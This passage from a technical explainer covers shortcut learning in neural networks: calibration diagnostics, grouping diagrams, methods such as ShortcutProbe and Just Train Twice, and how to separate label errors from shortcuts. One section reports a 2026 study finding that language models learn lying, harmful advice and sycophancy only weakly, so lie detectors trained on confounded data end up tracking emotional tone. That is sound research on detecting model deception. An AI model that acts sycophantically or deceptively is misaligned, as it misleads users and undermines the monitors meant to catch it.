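The penalty gave the best result on all three datasets. But pooled recalibration, which ignores the domains, accounts for about half of the improvement on Camelyon17 and most of it on CivilComments. FMoW is the only dataset where nearly all of the improvement depends on treating the domains separately. The penalty method also trains new top layers on validation data, so part of its advantage may come from the extra training. On Camelyon17, the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 14.4 points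 over four runs, so the size of the improvement there is uncertain.

The hospital data support using calibration as a warning sign. Models with a lower average ECE in the four hospitals used for training tended to be more accurate in the fifth, which the researchers had held out because its images looked the most different.

### Which feature a language model learns

In the worked example, the log-odds on conflicting images equal colour's contribution minus shape's. In 2026, researchers used the same kind of measurement to rank the features that Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, learns from text. They chose 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and lying or accurate. For each pair of features, they trained the model on two of the four combinations, for example Spanish code as class X and English prose as class Y. This data doesn't show whether the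 classes stand for the language or the type of text.

They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, and averaged its log-odds in favour of one feature across the two groups. They could build 663 pairs of features and linked the values in each pair in both possible ways, which gave 1,326 contests.

A single number for each feature, its strength, predicted most of the results, much as chess ratings predict games. The expected log-odds that one feature wins over another are the difference between their strengths. When the researchers left out a pair and estimated the strengths from the others, they predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

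Features that affect the whole text, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. When emotional tone and lying conflicted, the fine-tuned model classified an unemotional text by its tone, even though every sentence in it was false, with log-odds of 5.6 (a probability of 0.996). A developer who wanted to detect lies would instead have trained a model that confidently detects emotional tone.

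A confidence histogram hides much of the difference between such results. In the same contest, an emotional but truthful text had log-odds of 10.4, a probability of 0.99997. Both texts fall in the top bin, although their odds differ by a factor of more than 100. When nearly all confidences are close to 1, plotting the log-odds is better.

In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning picked up the safety-related features more strongly, especially harmful advice. After a third combination, labelled by the weaker feature, was added to the training data, the model classified the fourth correctly in 69% of pairs. It mostly failed when the difference in strength between the two features was above about 12.7, and most of these failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

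The direction of the correlation between two features can also affect which one a model learns. A model trained to tell confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to tell confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. AI tools ran most of these experiments, and the researchers didn't review the code in detail. The researchers estimated about an 80% chance that the overall picture was correct.

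### Reading confidence on conflicting cases

Confident errors on conflicting cases are the clearest sign of a shortcut, provided that the model is usually right on aligned cases with the same true label. Both kinds of conflicting case need checking, for example collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one, because a model that always predicts the same class is confidently wrong on one kind and confidently right on the other. Such a model also fails on half of the aligned cases, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut does not. When the two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-1.7B produced a model that always predicted the same class.

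Low-confidence answers are harder to interpret. The shortcut and the genuine feature may favor different classes, as in model C, whose confidence was 0.5 whenever the drain and the lung outline conflicted. The image may also be hard to read, or the combination of features may be unfamiliar. Removing the cue helps distinguish these explanations. Without the drain, model C would rely on the outline alone, and its confidence would rise to 0.9. If a model's confidence stays low after the cue is removed, the model probably gets little evidence from the genuine feature.

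Confident correct answers on examples the model hasn't seen in training suggest that the genuine feature outweighs the shortcut, but the model may still use the shortcut. Suppose shape in the worked example indicated the correct class 99% of the time, and colour still did so in 90% of the training images. The best classifier would always follow shape, with a confidence of 0.999 when colour agreed and 0.917 when it didn't. With colour reversed, it would still be right 99% of the time, but the shortcut would make it underconfident, with a mean confidence of only 0.93.

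## Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

The tests so far need a suspected cue, such as a chest drain or a water background. Without one, a developer can look for groups of examples on which the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies, and then work out what the examples in each group have in common. The developer can find such groups by searching the network's internal features or by starting from its confident mistakes.

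### The grouping diagram

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a reliability diagram with two points in each bin instead of one. This grouping diagram makes grouping loss visible, the error from giving one confidence to cases with different true probabilities. To draw it, the developer takes these steps:

1. Run the network on held-out data. For each example, save the confidence, whether the answer was right, and the output of the last internal layer, which is the list of numbers from which the network computes its class scores.
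2. Divide the examples into two sets with the same distribution of confidence, and sort each set into 15 equal-width bins.
3. In each bin, fit a decision tree with a single split to the first set. The tree picks one of the internal numbers and a cut-off that puts half the examples on each side, choosing the number that best separates right answers from wrong ones.
4. Apply the same cut-offs to the second set and plot the accuracy of each half.

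The second set is essential because the tree searches hundreds or thousands of internal numbers for the best split. If each half of a bin holds 100 examples and the true accuracy is 0.8 everywhere, the difference in accuracy between the halves has a standard error of 0.057. The best of 1,000 independent splits would show a difference of nearly 0.2 by chance, but that difference would disappear on fresh examples.

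The diagram also gives a number. If half j of a bin contains nⱼ of its n examples and has accuracy accⱼ, the grouping loss that the split explains is:

Σ (nⱼ / n) · (accⱼ − acc)²

If a bin's two equal halves have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, the variance between them is 0.01. Noise inflates this figure, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise, here 0.0004 with 200 examples in each half and 0.004 with 20. They also subtract the variation caused by slightly different confidences within the bin. The result is a lower bound on how much accuracy varies within the bin, since accuracy can also vary within each half.

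### Results on images and text

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image models on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. For the estimates below, they allowed more than two regions per bin. The table shows five of the models, before and after recalibration by isotonic regression:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration loss, before / after | Grouping loss (lower bound), before / after |
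|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-16 | 30.1 | 0.044 / 0.000 | 0.019 / 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0 | 0.017 / 0.000 | 0.036 / 0.039 |
| Inception | 27.3 | 0.200 / 0.000 | 0.006 / 0.009 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4 | 0.057 / 0.000 | 0.010 / 0.009 |
| AlexNet | 12.6 | 0.063 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.003 |

Recalibration removed the calibration loss but left the grouping loss essentially unchanged. ConvNeXt had the largest grouping loss of the 15, although its calibration loss was among the smallest. A grouping loss of 0.036 would result if, at every confidence, the classifier were right 19 percentage points more often than average on half the images and 19 points less often on the other half. In ConvNeXt's grouping diagram, the two halves remain far apart after recalibration, which is how the researchers found the overconfident and underconfident parts mentioned earlier.

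On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the estimates were close to zero for every model, with a maximum of 0.003. On corrupted photographs, ConvNeXt's grouping loss was 0.021 when every image had artificial snow, but 0.008 when each image had one of 19 corruptions chosen at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suspect that the effects of different corruptions cancel out. Drawing a separate diagram for each data source may therefore help.

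The text experiment showed a similar contrast. It used BART, a language model trained to judge whether a question belongs to a given topic, such as science and mathematics. On new questions about the five topics in its training data, BART was right 88.2% of the time and its estimated grouping loss was zero. On questions about five unseen topics, it was right 71.1% of the time and its estimated grouping loss was 0.015, both before and after recalibration.

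### When the split can find a shortcut

The tree can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the last internal layer contains information that distinguishes them. Consider model A, which detects collapsed lungs by the drain alone. When it predicts a collapsed lung, it is right on 98.8% of the images in which the outline also suggests a collapse, and on 50% of the others. If the last layer still encodes the outline, a balanced split can produce halves with accuracies of about 99% and 81%. If training has discarded the outline, nothing in the layer separates the two kinds of image, and the diagram shows no difference even though the model relies entirely on the shortcut. Repeating the procedure with an earlier layer may help, since that layer may still contain the missing information.

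The two predicted classes also need separate diagrams. If a bin mixes both of model A's predicted classes, accuracy is 90% both for images whose outline suggests a collapse and for the rest. The outline predicts an error only in combination with the model's answer, so a single split by outline can't separate the errors. With two classes, plotting the probability of the positive class keeps the predictions separate.

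A balanced split can also miss rare groups. Suppose blond men make up 0.9% of a test set, as they do of the CelebA training images, and the tree puts them all in one half, where they make up 1.8% of the images. If the classifier is about 41% accurate on blond men and 95% accurate on everyone else, its accuracy on the two halves differs by only one percentage point. Detecting that difference at two standard errors requires about 3,800 images in each half. A tree with smaller regions would isolate the group better, if the test set has enough images to fill them.

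The comparison of models A and B showed that grouping loss alone doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. The halves may differ because one contains harder images. On ImageNet-R, visual inspection suggested that the splits reflected an image's realism or type of rendition. The models did better than average on sketches and worse on embroidery and tattoos, which may be harder to recognise.

### Inspecting confident errors

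A simpler method is to look at the wrong answers in the top confidence bin. Some confident errors are normal, so it helps to check first that there are more of them than the confidences imply, as in the top bin of the earlier five-bin example.

A feature that many errors share means little until its frequency is compared with that in correctly classified images of the same true class. Suppose a model classifies 40 healthy lungs as collapsed with high confidence, and 24 of those images show a drain. Among 40 healthy lungs that it classified correctly, only 4 do. The difference of 50 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so it is unlikely to be chance. Comparing the errors with *correct* predictions of a collapsed lung would hide the pattern, because drains are common there too. A cue that drives a prediction should be common among all images given that prediction, whether it is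 right or wrong. Within a single true class, the cue should be rarer among images given a different prediction.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) automates a version of this comparison. It takes examples the model assigned to one class, some correctly and some not, and searches the last internal layer for a few directions that are enough to produce that prediction in both groups. It then retrains the last layer so that those directions alone no longer predict the label. The search works best on held-out examples with confident predictions. On Waterbirds, using the training images instead barely improved the model, because it already classified all of them correctly.

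With held-out data, accuracy on the worst group rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. Zheng and colleagues used group labels only to measure the results, not to train the models or choose their settings. But in a separate test on chest X-rays, the method still helped when the directions were random, so better accuracy is weak evidence that the directions the method finds correspond to the shortcut.

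### Guessing the conflicting examples from early mistakes

Earlier training methods used mistakes in a similar way, to guess which training examples conflict with a shortcut and give them more weight. They rely on the tendency of networks to learn an easy shortcut first and the exceptions later. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability it gives to the true label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence and one with p = 0.01 keeps 10%, so the first network increasingly specialises in what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by:

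weight = loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

An aligned example with losses of 0.01 and 0.09 gets a weight of 0.1, and a conflicting one with losses of 3 and 1 gets 0.75. On coloured digits with 99.5% aligned training images, this weighting raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss, reached 59.7%.

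*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler procedure. They train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a new network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. Stopping early matters because a network that has memorised every training example makes no errors to collect. On four image and text datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. It doesn't need group labels for the training data, but Liu and colleagues found that choosing its settings well requires group labels for a small validation set. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't supply those labels.

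A network's early layers can play the same role as its early epochs. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) applies this idea to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The method reads predictions from an intermediate layer and uses them to reweight the examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to fall as the readout moved deeper into the network, and all three earlier positions worked better than the final layer.

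Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, use early layers to detect possible shortcuts rather than to retrain the model. At each layer, they predict an example's class from the training examples with the most similar internal features. The example's prediction depth is the first layer after which this prediction no longer changes. If many examples have a low prediction depth on a task that people find difficult, the network may be using a shortcut. When they added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, at a different position for each class, the average depth fell from about 5 layers to 1. The network then classified only about 8% of the unpatched images correctly. In all their experiments, the peak at low prediction depths appeared within two epochs. But genuine features can also be easy to learn, so the method is reliable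 only if its users judge correctly how hard the task should be.

### Recent methods without group labels

Work in 2025 moved towards correcting trained models with little or no group information, as *ShortcutProbe* does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, average the internal features of each class and look for examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. They treat these as the conflicting examples. Their analysis uses the same kind of artificial data as the earlier study by Puli and colleagues, with a genuine feature of size 1 and a shortcut of size B that is right in a share ρ of cases. The rule separates aligned from conflicting examples if:

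(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

B must be above 1.12 for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and above 2.24 for one that is right 60% of the time, so the method can miss a weak shortcut. On the paper's benchmarks, it improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by an average of about 20 percentage points.

Researchers don't agree on how much weight confident mistakes should get. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, train a model to output an amount of evidence for each class, eₖ, which is zero or more. With K classes, its uncertainty is:

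u = K / Σ (eₖ + 1)

The retraining formula gives correctly classified examples a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of u. With two classes, a mistake with 18 units of evidence gets a weight of 0.1, while a mistake with no evidence gets 1. The most confident mistakes therefore get the least weight, whereas Nam and colleagues' formula tends to give them the most. Lower weights limit the damage from wrong labels, but they also reduce the influence of any conflicting examples that the model gets confidently wrong.

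### Memorised exceptions and unreliable clusters

A 2026 comparison shows how hard these problems are when data are scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender trained 18-layer ResNets on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of these had only 800 training images, and just eight of those were in each rare combination of class and cue. The table compares the worst group's accuracy on training and test images for five versions:

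| Task | Cue | Worst group, training (%) | Worst group, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 100.0 | 1.8 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast of the hospital | 100.0 | 9.2 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 100.0 | 38.2 |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 49.4 | 48.1 |

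In the first four rows, the networks had memorised the exceptions, so a confidence plot of the conflicting training images would probably look excellent, and a search for confident training errors would find nothing. In the last row, where the network hadn't memorised its training images, training accuracy gave a good idea of test accuracy. Held-out data avoid the memorisation problem, but the validation sets for the first four tasks contained only two images of each rare combination, so accuracy on each combination could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

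Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the groups without labels. For each image, they computed a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction, and then clustered similar heatmaps. When the cue was background brightness, this recovered the groups almost perfectly. When it was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the images placed in one of the rare groups belonged there, and when it was gender, they found no usable clusters. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew most clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

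Some clusters reflected features that nobody had planned. In the tissue images, one cluster contained pictures partly covered by a black bar, which appeared only in the healthy class. In the portraits, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Such features may be real shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

The correction method with the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions needs no group labels. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The method raised average group accuracy on the squares from 51.1% to 94.5%, but made no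 difference on one version of the tissue images.

### Label errors and hard cases

Mislabelled examples look much like examples that conflict with the shortcut, because in both cases the model confidently disagrees with the given label. Nam and colleagues point out that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late in training, so learning speed doesn't tell them apart.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images conflict with a shortcut and another 200 have wrong labels. An early model might misclassify 90 of the conflicting images and 190 of the mislabelled ones, so only about a third of its mistakes would be on images that conflict with the shortcut. If each misclassified image were then included 20 times, as in *Just Train Twice*, about a quarter of the labels in the new training set would be wrong.

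The best check is to have people relabel a sample of the confident errors without seeing the original label or the model's answer. If they choose the model's answer, the original label was probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the case is hard, or the input may not contain enough information. The errors most relevant to a shortcut are those on which people easily agree with the original label. The sample should also include some of the model's correct answers, to show how often the relabellers disagree with the original labels in general.

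Label errors can also form clusters. If one hospital records the disease by a different rule, its images will appear unusually often among the confident errors, and the hospital's markings will look like a shortcut. Relabelling some images from each hospital by a common rule would reveal the difference in labelling.

### From a cluster to a named suspect

To test a cluster, the developer has to describe it in terms that someone can apply without seeing the model's output, such as "images with a black bar along one edge" rather than "images that the network finds confusing". To find such a description, it helps to compare the examples nearest the centre of the cluster with examples outside the cluster that have the same true class and similar confidence.

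Heatmaps can suggest what the shortcut is. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and found that many predictions settled in its early layers. Heatmaps of those layers highlighted chest drains and irrelevant marks. Altered images like those in the 2026 comparison can be more specific. In one of its examples, the generative model was supposed to turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one, but it left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark more opaque. This suggests that the watermark's opacity matters, which a heatmap of the same corner wouldn't show.

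The next step is to label the proposed cue on new examples, including ones the model classified correctly. Reusing the examples that suggested the cue would exaggerate its effect, because the developer chose the cluster for its errors. Testing 20 unrelated properties at a 5% false alarm rate would also produce one false positive on average.

The cue must also predict the label in the training data. If black bars are equally common in training images of healthy and diseased tissue, the model probably didn't learn them as a shortcut, though they may still make images harder to read. A cue that passes this check can then be tested with the methods described earlier, such as balancing the groups, comparing images with the same true label, and editing images to remove only the cue.

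Murali and colleagues tested their suspicion about drains by comparing two sets of patients with collapsed lungs against the same healthy patients. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for the patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. This supports the suspicion, although larger collapses in the patients with drains could also explain the difference. Painting over the drains in the images would help separate the two explanations.
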